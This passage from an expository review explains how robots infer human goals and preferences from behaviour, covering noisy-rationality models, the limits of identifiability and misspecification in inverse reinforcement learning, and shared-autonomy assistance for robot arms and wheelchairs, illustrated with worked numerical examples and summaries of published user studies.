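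The guarantee holds only if the observer knows β and fixes the overall level of the rewards by convention, since adding the same amount to every reward leaves the person's choices unchanged. The bound applies only after she has tried every option, and it becomes loose if she chooses some of them very rarely. The researchers conjecture that an observer can also match the probabilities of her choices with an error that grows only as the square root of the number of choices.

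Both assumptions also exclude a common failure to learn. A person might have one bad cup from machine B, never try it again and so never discover that she would usually prefer it. Her regret keeps growing at a constant rate and her estimates never approach the true rewards, so neither guarantee applies. The Boltzmann formula doesn't represent deliberate exploration, in which she picks a film because it is unfamiliar. An observer would need a model of her curiosity to avoid mistaking it for a preference.

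### The computing cost

The office example has only four combinations of goal and belief, but the number grows quickly with more facts. Ten yes-or-no facts, such as whether each of ten doors is locked, give 1,024 possible states of the world. A person may also be unsure about each fact. If the robot assumes she gives each fact a probability of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and treats the facts as independent, there are about 26 billion possible beliefs.

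For each combination, the robot also has to predict what the person would do, which means solving a POMDP. Her plan has to cover what she will do after each thing she might see, and whether it is worth going to look. Finding the best plan is intractable in general, though Baker and colleagues note that approximate solvers can handle some problems with millions of states. In their first experiment, they calculated plans on a grid of beliefs. In the second, they used a point-based algorithm, which plans for only a selection of the possible beliefs.

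Evans and colleagues also used a grid, restricting preferences, beliefs and biases to a few values each and checking every combination. This works for a small neighbourhood with a handful of restaurants, but each extra quantity multiplies the number of combinations. For the spacecraft game, Reddy and colleagues drew 100 random versions of the physics and estimated how likely each was to be the one the player had in mind. They found that the game's speed mattered much more than the other six settings, so they also searched over speed alone.

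Another shortcut is to assume that the person knows the true state even if the observer doesn't, as *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* does. Its program lists every combination of goal and starting state, weights each by its prior probability, and multiplies that weight by the probability of each observed action. It doesn't need to list the person's beliefs separately, because they are assumed to match the state. The robot could infer a hidden spill this way, but it could never conclude that she is wrong about the coffee machine.

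Baker and colleagues suggest that people may save effort by alternating between inferring desires and inferring beliefs. An observer could first treat all initial beliefs as equally likely and infer what the student wants from his whole path, then use this to infer what he believed when he set out. They left testing this to future work.

A designer can also list only the beliefs that would change the person's behaviour. The woman in the office has beliefs about the weather and the colour of the carpet, but only her belief about the machine affects which corridor she takes. *Belief Attribution as Mental Explanation* (2025) examines whether people select beliefs in a similar way when they explain behaviour. Participants watched a player search for a key to a locked door and ranked three statements about what the player believed. The paper's model scores each candidate belief by how well it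 explains the player's actions. A robot could use these scores to decide which false belief to correct first, if that belief is on its list.

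## Checking whether the data can settle the answer

If two explanations predict the same behaviour in every situation a robot observes, its choice between them depends on its prior. Some of these ambiguities are harmless, and others disappear once the robot sees the person in a new environment. But if the robot doesn't know how a person turns wants into actions, no amount of observation can settle what she wants.

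### Scale

The noisy-rationality formula contains β and the Q-values only as a product. Suppose a commuter takes the shorter of two routes 88% of the time. The odds are about 7.4 to 1, so β times the difference in Q-value is about 2. She may care a lot about the difference but choose carelessly (a difference of 20 with β = 0.1), or she may care little but choose carefully (0.2 with β = 10), and the formula gives the same 88% in both cases.

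She prefers the shorter route either way, so a robot that only helps her choose a route can ignore the question. But a robot that can give a lift to only one of two commuters needs to know who would lose more by walking. The commuter who chooses more consistently may have more to lose, or may just be more careful. The robot could estimate each commuter's β from choices between sums of money, but it would have to assume that both are as careful with routes as with money, and that a euro is worth the same to each.

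### Loans and bets

In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) work out which other changes to a reward function leave behaviour the same. Their model includes a discount factor, γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, so a reward one step from now counts γ times as much as the same reward now. If the observer knows β, γ and the effects of every action, only two kinds of change leave a noisily rational person's behaviour the same.

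One is potential shaping, which replaces the reward R for moving from state s to state s′ by action a with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s),

where Φ (phi) gives each state a number, its potential. Suppose γ = 0.9, and Φ is 1,000 for the kitchen and 0 elsewhere. The new reward function pays a woman 900 when she enters the kitchen and charges her 1,000 when she leaves. If she leaves one step later, the charge is worth 900 to her on entry, so the two cancel. If she stays, she pays 100 per step, and the total still cancels. The change amounts to a loan at exactly her own interest rate, so it never affects what she does.

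The other change works like a fair bet. Suppose she slips on an icy ramp one time in ten. A reward function could add 100 when she gets down safely and subtract 900 when she slips. The average change in her reward is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 900 = 0, so her behaviour again stays the same.

Both changes are harmless if the robot acts in the environment where it learned the reward function, because all compatible reward functions recommend the same actions there. But if more ice forms and the chance of slipping rises to 11%, the bet loses 10 on average. If the robot plans with γ = 0.89, the kitchen loan gains 10. Multiplying the loan or the bet by a thousand multiplies these errors by a thousand. Skalse and Abate prove that after any change in the effects of actions, however small, some compatible reward functions are essentially as far apart as their measure allows. The same is true of a change in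 γ, unless actions have no effect on what happens next.

This is a worst case over all possible reward functions, including very strange ones. The drone that Fisac and colleagues built avoids the problem because the reward function it uses to model people contains only walking distance and a goal. But that restriction is an assumption, and because of it the drone could never learn that someone is afraid of slipping.

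### Separating the planner from the reward

So far we have assumed that the observer knows how the person turns wants into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner. The planner turns the reward function into a policy and contains all of the person's skill and biases. They assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so it has nothing left to learn by watching.

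Suppose a man wants to catch the 8:00 train but misses it two mornings in five because he underestimates the walk to the station. The table compares this explanation with three others that fit his behaviour equally well.

| His planner | His reward function | What a robot would conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Plans sensibly but underestimates walking times | Rewards catching the train | It should wake him earlier |
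| Produces his actual behaviour for any reward function | Zero everywhere | Nothing it does matters to him |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever he does, 0 for anything else | He meant to miss the train |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever he does, 0 for anything else | It should stop him from doing whatever he is about to do |

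Armstrong and Mindermann call the last three explanations degenerate. Reversing both the reward function and the planner in the sensible explanation gives another explanation, in which the man wants to miss the train but is bad at it, since he catches it three mornings in five.

Any reward function fits the person's behaviour if the observer pairs it with a suitable planner. So whatever the robot does, its regret under some of these reward functions is at least half the largest regret possible.

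### Why simplicity does not choose the right explanation

Preferring the simplest explanation gives little reason to reject the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the planner and the reward function. If an explanation fits, running its planner on its reward function gives the man's policy, so no fitting explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for that policy. Adding a few lines to that program is enough to build any of the degenerate explanations, so they are close to the shortest possible.

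The sensible explanation is probably longer, because it has to specify his biases. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, in which an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of a social security number, changes how much people will pay for something. A full explanation would have to state how large this effect is for chocolate and for wine, and why the two differ. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and sometimes change their minds when they hear an argument. These are reasons to expect a long program, but Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the sensible explanation is longer.

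The argument about the mirror image doesn't need the conjecture, since reversing two signs adds very little to a program. However, a small difference in length can still matter, because the usual simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit. A difference of 20 bits would favour the shorter explanation by about a million to one. The proof limits the difference but doesn't show which explanation is shorter, and that can depend on the programming language. An observer would need some other reason to trust a language that happened to favour the right explanation.

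Counting the program's running time as well doesn't solve the problem. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex excludes the three degenerate explanations, but Armstrong and Mindermann expect other degenerate explanations to replace them.

Evidence about how a person reaches a decision could help more. In one of their examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand, which only four tens can beat. Bob is playing confidently, and Alice calls his bet. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he will. She calls in either case, even though the two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand. Someone who could inspect her reasoning would see whether she had used the cards or Bob's manner, but would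 first have to know which parts of it represented the cards and which represented his manner.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Behaviour alone cannot supply these assumptions. People often agree about one another's motives, so they presumably share many such assumptions.

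### Why inverse decision theory can still recover c

Laidlaw and Russell prove that an observer can recover a doctor's loss parameter c even if she chooses badly and the observer doesn't know which evidence she ignores. This is consistent with the impossibility argument because their assumptions exclude all the degenerate explanations.

Suppose the doctor treats everyone whose probability of a heart attack is at least 0.1. Laidlaw and Russell assume that a mistake is always worse than the correct decision. This rules out the possibility that she cares about nothing and treats from 0.1 out of habit, because her losses would then all be zero. It also rules out the possibility that she wants to make mistakes and is bad at making them. In the basic model, her loss depends only on her decision and on whether the patient is having a heart attack. It can't vary with the patient's record, so the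 model also rules out the possibility that she cares only about doing exactly what she does with each patient.

None of these assumptions comes from her decisions, but few people would dispute them for an emergency doctor. The positive result also requires two more doubtful assumptions, that the observer knows the probabilities and that the doctor's errors come from choosing among a limited set of rules. A doctor who doubles the odds violates the second assumption, and the observer then recovers the wrong c. The result therefore supports Armstrong and Mindermann's point that an observer needs assumptions, and it shows that a few can be enough.

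### When the human model is wrong

Ambiguity means that several answers fit the data even if the observer has the right model of the person. If the model is wrong, the observer can instead end up with a single precise answer that is false.

In the strict sense, a misspecified model cannot reproduce the person's behaviour with any parameter values, so the error will show up with enough data. Skalse and Abate use the term more broadly, for any model that links rewards to behaviour differently from the way the person does. Such a model may still fit perfectly. If the reward function can take any form, a noisy-rationality model can reproduce any behaviour in which the person takes every action at least occasionally, so a good fit is no evidence that the model is right.

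Skalse and Abate call a model robust to a particular error if every reward function it could infer from the person's behaviour is equivalent to the true one. Under the weaker of their two standards, equivalent reward functions recommend the same best actions. Under the stronger, they also rank all policies in the same order.

Noisy rationality is compared with two other models. One assumes that people always choose optimally. The other, maximum causal entropy, assumes that a person maximises her reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably, so she avoids plans that leave no room for error.

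| The observer assumes | Errors that leave the best actions right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal choice | None | None |
| Noisy rationality | Any, if she takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | Only a wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some, but with no simple description | Only a wrong weight on unpredictability |

An earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), likewise found noisy rationality the most robust of the three and optimal choice the least. This supports using noisy rationality as a default, but the condition in the table can fail. Most people in the cup-stacking study chose the tower with the lower expected reward, so an observer using the noisy-rationality model would wrongly infer that this tower was the better choice.

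It can also fail when people allow for their own mistakes. Suppose a direct train takes 60 minutes, and a route with a change takes 55 minutes, or 85 if the traveller misses the connection. A traveller who misses one connection in four would average 62.5 minutes with the change, so she usually takes the direct train. An observer who assumes she would always make the connection will conclude she dislikes changing trains.

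In Skalse and Abate's result for β, the reward function can take any form, so scaling the rewards up or down can compensate for a wrong β. In the earlier example of the door and the desk, known distances fixed the rewards, so they could not compensate, and assuming too high a β made the robot too confident about the goal.

None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or to wrong assumptions about the effects of actions. Suppose a woman with γ = 0.9 doesn't mind whether she borrows 900 now and repays 1,000 a year later. An observer who assumes γ = 0.89 values the loan at +10, and has to explain her indifference by wrongly inferring a dislike of borrowing equivalent to losing 10. If the loan were a hundred times larger, the inferred dislike would be too.

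### How small errors become large ones

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate ask how far behaviour can depart from a model before the error in the inferred reward passes a chosen limit. A small departure can be enough, because in the noisy-rationality model differences in value depend on the logarithms of action probabilities, and a small change in the probability of a rare action changes its logarithm a lot.

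Suppose a driver considers a crash as bad as a delay of 10,000 minutes, and β is 1 per minute. Under the model, she would practically never press the accelerator instead of the brake, but her foot slips and she does so once in 1,000 stops. The model is wrong about only 0.1% of her actions, yet a robot that fits it to her behaviour will infer that a crash is only log(999), or 6.9, minutes worse than braking, and so would accept a certain crash to save her seven minutes.

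Adding a fixed chance of a slip to the model removes this error. But then almost any value above about ten minutes fits her behaviour, so the robot learns only that a crash is at least that bad.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan also studied how errors in a human model affect the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues measure the error by the numerical distance between two reward functions. This can mislead, because adding a large fair loan to a reward function changes its numbers greatly without changing the behaviour, while a tiny change can reverse a close choice. Skalse and Abate use a distance that gives upper and lower bounds on how much a robot could lose by optimising the wrong reward function. They also point out that Hong and colleagues assume a single best-fitting reward function, which rarely exists in practice.

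### When irrational behaviour reveals more

Departures from optimal choice can make a person's preferences easier to infer. A perfectly rational commuter always takes the fastest of three routes. If that route closes, a robot that has watched her for years still can't tell which of the other two she would prefer. A noisily rational commuter occasionally takes each of them, and takes the better one more often. Skalse and Abate prove more generally that noisily rational behaviour determines how a person ranks all policies in the environment where the robot observed her, but optimal behaviour does not, except in the trivial case of one state and two actions.

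A consistent bias, like that of the optimist in *Human irrationality* by Chan, Critch and Dragan, can also help the observer infer the reward. But the observer has to know which kind of irrationality is present. If the commuter takes the slowest route only when she is daydreaming, the frequency of that mistake shows how often she daydreams, not how much she dislikes the route. According to Skalse and Abate, Chan and colleagues' experiments also confirmed that a more accurate model reduces the error in the inferred reward.

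### A checklist of remedies

An analyst can use the following checks before relying on an inferred reward function.

| Check | What it can settle | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Vary the environment | Which consequences of an action matter to the person | She wants the same things in each environment and knows what has changed |
| Measure her beliefs | Whether a choice reflects her beliefs or her values | She acts on the beliefs that she reports |
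| Predict behaviour in held-out situations | Whether the human model is wrong | The new situations are ones where rival models disagree |
| Ask targeted questions | Trade-offs that her behaviour has not revealed | The robot knows what is missing, and her answers match what she wants |
| Report every compatible answer | Whether the ambiguity affects the robot's decision | The true explanation is on the list |

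### Changing the situation

In the icy ramp example, the woman slips one time in ten. She may lose 10 points whenever she slips, or she may dislike the ramp itself and lose 1 point whenever she uses it. Her average loss per use is 1 point in both cases, so her behaviour is the same. If the chance of slipping rises to 30%, her average loss becomes 3 points in the first case and stays at 1 in the second. If she would lose 2 points by taking nearby stairs instead, she should now prefer them only if she minds slipping.

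Skalse and Abate credit Cao and colleagues (2021) with proving that combining observations from different environments reduces ambiguity about the reward, if people follow the maximum causal entropy model and the reward depends only on the state and the action. The method can't detect potential shaping, which adds reward at one step and takes back its discounted equivalent later, because the two still balance when the environment's dynamics change. Such shaping is harmless as long as the robot uses the person's discount factor. The method also can't separate the planner from the reward, because the degenerate explanations fit what a person would do in every environment.

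The test on the ramp also depends on what she knows. If she hasn't noticed the extra ice, she will keep using the ramp, and the robot will wrongly conclude that she doesn't mind slipping. The analyst could ask her how likely she thinks she is to slip, or infer it from tasks where her goal is known, as Reddy and colleagues did with their spacecraft game. This check is especially valuable because none of the standard models is reliable when its assumption about the effects of actions is wrong.

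In a held-out test, the analyst fits a model to behaviour in some situations and uses it to predict behaviour in others. Watching the same traveller choose between the same two trains for another month would mostly test whether the first sample was large enough. A better test is to offer her a 58-minute route with a connection she can't miss. If she avoided the earlier route because she misses connections, she should take this one. If she dislikes changing trains enough to give up five minutes, she should still take the 60-minute direct train.

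A wrong prediction is good evidence against the model, but a correct prediction is weaker evidence for the inferred reward. In the experiments on learned biases, the network that predicted best had inferred almost worthless rewards, and Armstrong and Mindermann's degenerate explanations would pass every test of prediction.

### Asking about what the data left out

If a person's behaviour never revealed a trade-off, the robot can ask her about it. In Merker and colleagues' method, the robot discards what it learned about features she neglected in her demonstrations and asks about those instead. It picks the pair of paths whose comparison should reduce its uncertainty most. A language model also identifies features irrelevant to the task, and the robot assumes these hardly matter.

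In simulations of two tasks, this improved the reward the robot achieved by an average of 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten, compared with a standard method that treated all the demonstrations as equally reliable.

In the simulations with one neglected feature, telling the person to look at that feature helped at first, but performance later declined as the robot asked more questions. If she judges paths only by how close the mug comes to her, her answers don't show how much closer to the laptop she would let it pass to keep it farther from herself. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the person's attention again once the robot has learned about the neglected feature, but they haven't tested this.

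In their study with 12 people, discarding the unreliable information and explaining what to look at each significantly improved the inferred reward, and the two worked better together. Participants found the questions easier with an explanation but didn't significantly prefer having one. One participant was unsure how much weight to give the highlighted feature compared with the others, the same trade-off the simulated robot failed to learn.

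The study has two limits as a test of identifiability. Merker and colleagues told participants what the robot should aim for, so the results show how well the robot recovers assigned preferences. They also gave the robot the correct list of neglected features. Outside an experiment, the robot has to infer this list, and their simulations show that it discards good information when it wrongly marks a feature as neglected.

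### Acting on a set of answers

Some ambiguity usually remains after these checks. The analyst can then report all the reward functions that fit the data, as Swartz and colleagues did with their region of losses. Skalse and Abate suggest measuring the size of this set by the greatest distance between any two of its members.

A robot often benefits more from checking whether the explanations in the set lead to different actions. Suppose the robot can't tell whether the woman minds slipping or dislikes the ramp itself, and salting the ramp would prevent every slip. Salting saves her an average of 1 point per trip in the first case and nothing in the second. If the work of salting is equivalent to a loss of 0.2 points per trip, the robot should find out more before it starts. If the robot only has to stay off the ramp while she is on it, the right action is the same under both explanations,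 so it can leave the question open.

The set covers only the uncertainty that the model allows. An analyst who assumes a single discount factor and a single kind of error may get a narrow set that doesn't contain the true reward function. Repeating the calculation with other plausible discount factors, beliefs and human models, and combining the results, gives a wider set that better reflects the analyst's uncertainty. The analyst still has to limit which models to include, because allowing every possible planner would put every reward function in the set.

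## Assisting a person whose goal is uncertain

A person with little use of her hands can steer a robot arm with a joystick, but the joystick controls only two or three directions of movement at once, and the arm usually has six or seven joints. The review *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025) describes the control channels available to people with motor impairments as low-bandwidth, noisy and tiring. Shared autonomy combines her commands with assistance from the robot. The robot has to infer what she is reaching for while she is still steering, and decide when and how much to help. Powered wheelchairs and artificial hands raise the same problem.

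### When help is worth the risk

Suppose the robot can take over and finish a reach. If it has predicted the right object, this saves her 3 seconds. If it has predicted the wrong one, she loses 10 seconds steering the arm back. With a probability p that the prediction is right, taking over saves an average of

3p − 10(1 − p)

seconds. This is positive only when p is more than 10/13, or about 0.77.

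The doctor's treatment rule has the same form. If "yes" means that the robot helps, a false positive wastes 10 seconds and a false negative fails to save 3 seconds, so c = 10/13.

The rule works only if the probability is accurate. In the earlier example of the door and the desk, a robot that overstated β gave the door a probability of 0.97 when the correct value was 0.75. With these time penalties, it would act when it should wait, and lose a quarter of a second on average.

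Waiting also reduces the time the robot can save, because less of her reach is left to speed up. If the robot waits until it is nearly certain, she may have almost finished. If correct help would save only 2 seconds by the time the robot has better evidence, the threshold rises to 10/12, or 0.83.

### Blending two commands

A robot can also take over only partly. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, describe assistance as a weighted average:

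robot's movement = (1 − α) × U + α × P,

where U is the person's command, P is the movement the robot would choose for the goal it predicts, and α (alpha) is the robot's share of control, from 0 to 1. If she steers the hand straight ahead at 10 centimetres per second, and the robot would move it 8 centimetres ahead and 6 to the left, then α = 0.5 moves it 9 ahead and 3 to the left.

They propose that α should grow with the robot's confidence in its prediction. In an earlier conference paper, *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation* (2012), they used a simple measure based on distance:

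confidence = max(0, 1 − d/D),

where d is the distance to the predicted object and D is the distance beyond which the robot doesn't help. If D is 1 metre, confidence is 0.4 at 60 centimetres and 0.9 at 10.

The nearest object is not always the right prediction. Suppose the hand has moved 20 centimetres. A bottle that was 40 centimetres away is now 30 away, and a cup that was 50 away is now 32 away. The bottle is nearer, but a person who wanted it would have made a 10-centimetre detour, compared with 2 centimetres for the cup. If the cost of a reach is its length, Dragan and Srinivasa's second method becomes

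P(goal | path) ∝ P(goal) × exp(−β × detour),

which favours the cup.

On recorded reaches, the second method identified the right object for much more of each reach than the nearest-object method did. The target was always the farther of two objects, which put the nearest-object method at a disadvantage, but the second method was estimated to stay ahead even without that disadvantage.

The second method has its own weakness when objects are in line. Suppose one object is 30 centimetres straight ahead and another is 60. The hand moves 20 centimetres forward and drifts 3 centimetres to the side. The detour is about 0.7 centimetres for the near object and 0.3 for the far one, so this small wobble makes the robot favour the far one. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest correcting this with a prior that favours closer objects.

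### Timid and aggressive help

In the 2012 experiment, eight students controlled a robot arm with their own movements, which a camera system tracked. They reached for easy and hard objects. The robot predicted the right object in half of the tasks and initially predicted the wrong one in the other half. In its timid mode, the robot's share of control rose with its confidence but never reached 100%. In its aggressive mode, it took over completely once its confidence passed a threshold.

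A reach took about 28 seconds on average. Tasks took 30.1 seconds longer when the robot's prediction was wrong than when it was right, and hard tasks took 22.9 seconds longer than easy ones. The aggressive mode took 19.4 seconds longer than the timid mode overall, mostly because the robot was wrong so often. But when the prediction was right and the object was hard to reach, every participant was faster with aggressive help.

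Dragan and Srinivasa estimated that the aggressive mode would be faster overall if the robot was wrong less than 16% of the time, which implies that a wrong takeover lost about five times as much time as a right one saved. This 16% limit is an experimental counterpart to the help threshold, though it compares aggressive help with timid help rather than with no help. The estimate is rough because the study had only eight participants.

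Participants generally preferred the faster mode. But on easy tasks, when the prediction was right, the two modes took about the same time and opinions were divided. Some participants preferred timid help even though it was slightly slower, because they felt more in control.

The aggressive mode's mistakes were at least easy to notice. When the arm headed for the wrong object, people quickly steered against it, which lowered the robot's confidence and returned control to them. Two opposing commands can also cancel out when blended, stopping the arm. Dragan and Srinivasa prove that the person can always get the arm moving again by steering in another direction, unless the robot exactly counters every command she could give.

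### Helping before the goal is clear

A robot that assists only with the most likely goal may do nothing while two goals are equally likely, even if the same movement would help with both. Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, instead average over the goals. For each possible movement a, the robot calculates

Q(b, a, u) = Σ b(g) × Q_g(x, a, u),

where b(g) is the probability of goal g, x is the arm's position and u is the person's command. Q_g is the cost still to come if the robot makes this movement and then acts well for goal g, so the robot looks for movements with a low average.

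Suppose two cups are each 30 centimetres ahead, one 10 centimetres to the left and the other 10 to the right, and the person is equally likely to want either. Moving 5 centimetres straight ahead brings the hand 4.7 centimetres closer to both. Moving 5 centimetres towards the left cup brings it 5 centimetres closer to that cup and 3.8 closer to the other, an average of 4.4. The robot should therefore move straight ahead until it knows which cup she wants.

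The calculation is an approximation because each Q_g assumes that the robot will know the goal from the next step onwards. Gathering information therefore has no value in the calculation, so the robot never asks a question or makes a small movement to see whether she objects. Javdani and colleagues consider this suitable for shared autonomy because she keeps supplying information by steering, and questions would probably frustrate her. Their cost function also penalises departures from her command.

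The robot also has to avoid treating its own movements as evidence of the person's goal. If it moves the hand towards the left cup and then infers her goal from the hand's path, it will become more confident that she wants the left cup even if she has done nothing. Javdani and colleagues prevent this by inferring the goal only from her commands. Their model does not account for how the robot's help may change the way she steers.

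### Faster help that people liked less

Ten people used two joysticks to control a real robot arm and pick up a canteen, a block and a cup. All had experience in robotics, but none had used the system before. They all used both the averaging method and distance-based blending, and half started with each method.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Time to pick up an object | Significantly shorter with averaging (p = 0.006) |
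| Amount of joystick input | Significantly less with averaging (p = 0.021) |
| Would like to use the system, from 1 to 7 | Averaging 4.1, blending 4.9 |
| Preference, from 1 (blending) to 7 (averaging) | 2.9 |

The preference for blending was not statistically significant, but it was the opposite of what Javdani and colleagues had expected. One participant recognised that averaging was a little faster with practice but disliked the feeling that the robot had a mind of its own. Some people let the arm do most of the work and steered only to correct it. Participants who preferred blending often steered against the averaging robot, which suggests that it was approaching objects in a way they didn't want.

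The experiment does not isolate the benefit of averaging over goals. The averaging robot helped from the start of every reach, while the blending robot waited until the hand was near an object. Some of the time saved and some of the discomfort may have come from this difference in timing.

The designer can include the discomfort in the help threshold if they know how much it matters to the person. If she would give up 1 second to avoid each takeover, correct help is worth only 2 seconds and wrong help is as bad as losing 11. The threshold then rises from 0.77 to 11/13, or 0.85. For someone who would give up more than 3 seconds, this takeover is not worthwhile even if the robot is certain of her goal.

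### Allowing for a person's imprecise commands

A robot can misread a goal if it expects more precise steering than a person can manage. Jain and Argall (2019), in *Probabilistic Human Intent Recognition for Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics*, address goal inference for assistive robots. Their conference paper, *Recursive Bayesian Human Intent Recognition in Shared-Control Robotics* (2018), updates the probability of each goal with

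b_t(g) ∝ P(evidence | g) × Σ P(g | g′) × b_{t−1}(g′).

The sum allows for the person's goal to change between steps. The evidence includes the hand's distance from each object and the direction of the joystick. For the joystick, Jain and Argall use the Boltzmann formula, with a Q-value that depends on the angle between the person's command and the robot's own route to the object.

β is adjustable because difficult interfaces, impairments and obstacles can make commands less precise. This version, however, uses a single value, 0.045, fitted to data from a pilot experiment. Adapting β to each user would need a separate fit.

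Fitting β to each user could change whether the robot helps. Suppose the robot's β is right for most people, and each joystick reading favours the cup over the plate by 3 to 1. For a user whose commands are less reliable, the true β is half as large, so each reading should favour the cup by only about 1.7 to 1. After two readings, the robot gives the cup a probability of 0.90 and takes over. The correct probability is 0.75, just below the 0.77 threshold for taking over.

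Allowing for a change of goal lets the robot notice sooner that she has changed her mind. Suppose there are two goals, the robot gives the cup a probability of 0.999, and she turns towards the plate. If each new reading favours the plate by 3 to 1, a robot that assumes a fixed goal needs seven readings before it rates the plate as more likely than the cup. A robot that assumes a 10% chance of a change at each step, as Jain and Argall do, needs two.

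Their robot sets its share of control by the difference between the probabilities of the two most likely goals. It doesn't help when the difference is below 30 percentage points, and it takes a 70% share when the difference is above 90. Their printed formula for differences between 30 and 90 points would exceed 70%, so the table assumes that the share rises in a straight line from 0 to 70%. The last column uses the earlier example of a complete takeover, which either saves 3 seconds or wastes 10.

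| Probability of the likelier of two goals | Robot's share of control | Average time saved by a complete takeover |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0% | −3.5 seconds |
| 0.65 | 0% | −1.6 seconds |
| 0.80 | 35% | 0.4 seconds |
| 0.95 | 70% | 2.4 seconds |

The robot starts helping gently before it would be worth taking over completely. This is reasonable if the person can easily override a small push in the wrong direction.

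Jain and Argall tested the method with 12 able-bodied novices, who used a three-axis joystick and a six-jointed arm. They report that it inferred goals better than existing methods, including the two that Dragan and Srinivasa compared, and that it responded well when people changed goals. These results support combining several kinds of evidence, but they can't show that one β suits people with different impairments.

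Other work has looked at these differences more directly. *Characterization of Assistive Robot Arm Teleoperation* (2020) describes a pilot study in which 8 people with spinal cord injuries and 12 uninjured people performed everyday tasks with three kinds of interface. The researchers looked for signs in a person's steering that a robot could use to decide when to help, and asked whether algorithms need training data from each user. In *Interface-Aware Assistance for 7-DoF Robot Arm Teleoperation*, Nejati Javaremi, Loke and Argall (2024) developed personalised assistance that accounts for how the interface affects a person's precision, and evaluated it in case studies with people with spinal cord injuries.

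### When the goal is not on the list

The help threshold can also fail because the robot's list of goals is incomplete. Suppose the list contains a cup and a plate, but she is reaching for a shelf. Her path might have a probability of 1 in 10,000 if she wanted the cup and 1 in 1,000,000 if she wanted the plate. Neither goal explains her path well, but Bayes' rule compares only these two, so the cup gets a probability of 0.99 and the robot pulls her towards it.

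Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) addressed a similar problem in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human–Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*. A person may push a robot arm to correct its movement for a reason that none of the robot's features represents. For example, she may push a mug down because it is too high above the table, when the robot's only feature is the mug's distance from her laptop. If the push also brings the mug nearer to the laptop, the robot may infer that she cares less about the laptop.

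As Zurek, Bobu and colleagues explain in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (2021), the 2020 method estimates how well the known features explain a correction and scales its update to the robot's cost function in proportion. If an ordinary update would lower the weight on the laptop by 2 and the robot applies a tenth of it, the weight falls by 0.2. This makes the mistaken update smaller, but the robot still doesn't learn that height matters. Merker and colleagues' targeted questions would not reveal this either, because they cover only features on the robot's list.

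Zurek and colleagues applied the idea to shared autonomy. Like the drone that treated β as model confidence, their robot estimates β from the person's behaviour, but it does so separately for each goal:

β = (t × k) / (2 × (λ + excess cost)),

where t is the number of steps so far, k is the number of dimensions in the robot's command and λ (lambda) comes from the prior on β. The excess cost is the cost of her path so far, plus the cheapest way to finish, minus the cheapest path from the start. The person's share of control is then the smaller of 1 and 1/β, using the β of the most likely goal.

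For example, suppose her path has ten steps in three dimensions, ignoring λ. If its excess cost for the cup is 3, β is 5 and the robot gets 80% of the control. If the excess cost is 30, β is 0.5 and she keeps full control, no matter how much worse the plate explains her path. If β is low for every goal, the robot can also ask for demonstrations and learn a new goal or skill from them by IRL.

Zurek and colleagues tested this with 11 people from a university campus, most with a technical background. They used a simulated arm and a keyboard because of the COVID-19 pandemic. They compared the method with distance-based blending and with no help.

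| Task | Result with situational confidence |
|---|---|
| Reaching a known goal | Fewer key presses and less error than with no help, and no worse than blending |
| Reaching an unknown goal or pouring, before learning | Fewer key presses and less error than with blending, and about the same as with no help |
| Reaching the new goal, after five demonstrations | Fewer key presses than with no help, but no less error |
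| Pouring, after five demonstrations | Fewer key presses and more efficient movement than with no help |

Blending sometimes made movement in the pouring task more efficient, but only because it forced people towards the wrong goal and kept them from pouring. Efficiency is therefore a poor measure of assistance unless the person also completes the task.

Zurek and colleagues acknowledge that the method may mistake a very noisy operator with a known goal for one with a new goal. This is a drawback for the people most likely to need an assistive arm. If a tremor raised the excess cost to 20 in the example above, β would be 0.75 and the robot would give no help, even if it had predicted the right object. A designer could first measure each person's usual β on known tasks and treat only a drop below that level as a sign of a missing goal. This would need testing with people whose control varies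 over the day, because tiredness could also look like a new goal.

### Trials with disabled users

The participants in the main experiments on blending, averaging, intent recognition and situational confidence were students, people with robotics experience, able-bodied novices and young adults from a campus. The results may not apply to someone who finds a joystick painful or has practised with an assistive arm for years.

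Some of the newest trials have the same limitation. *CoNav Chair* (2025) compared manual, autonomous and shared control of a wheelchair with 21 unimpaired adults. The researchers chose unimpaired participants as a safety check before testing the chair with wheelchair users. Everyone used manual control first and shared control last, so practice could have improved the results for shared control, or tiredness could have worsened them.

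*Voluntary Triggering of Shared-Autonomous Prosthetic Control via IMU-Based Motion Gestures* (2026) examines an artificial hand that the user activates with a body movement, such as a flap of the elbow. Because the user chooses the moment, the robot has less to decide about when to help. Fourteen able-bodied people and one man with a congenital limb difference tested the gestures. Twelve of the fifteen, including the man, then compared manual, hybrid and autonomous control. The trial can show that the controls work for him, but one participant is too few to show how well they suit other people with limb differences.

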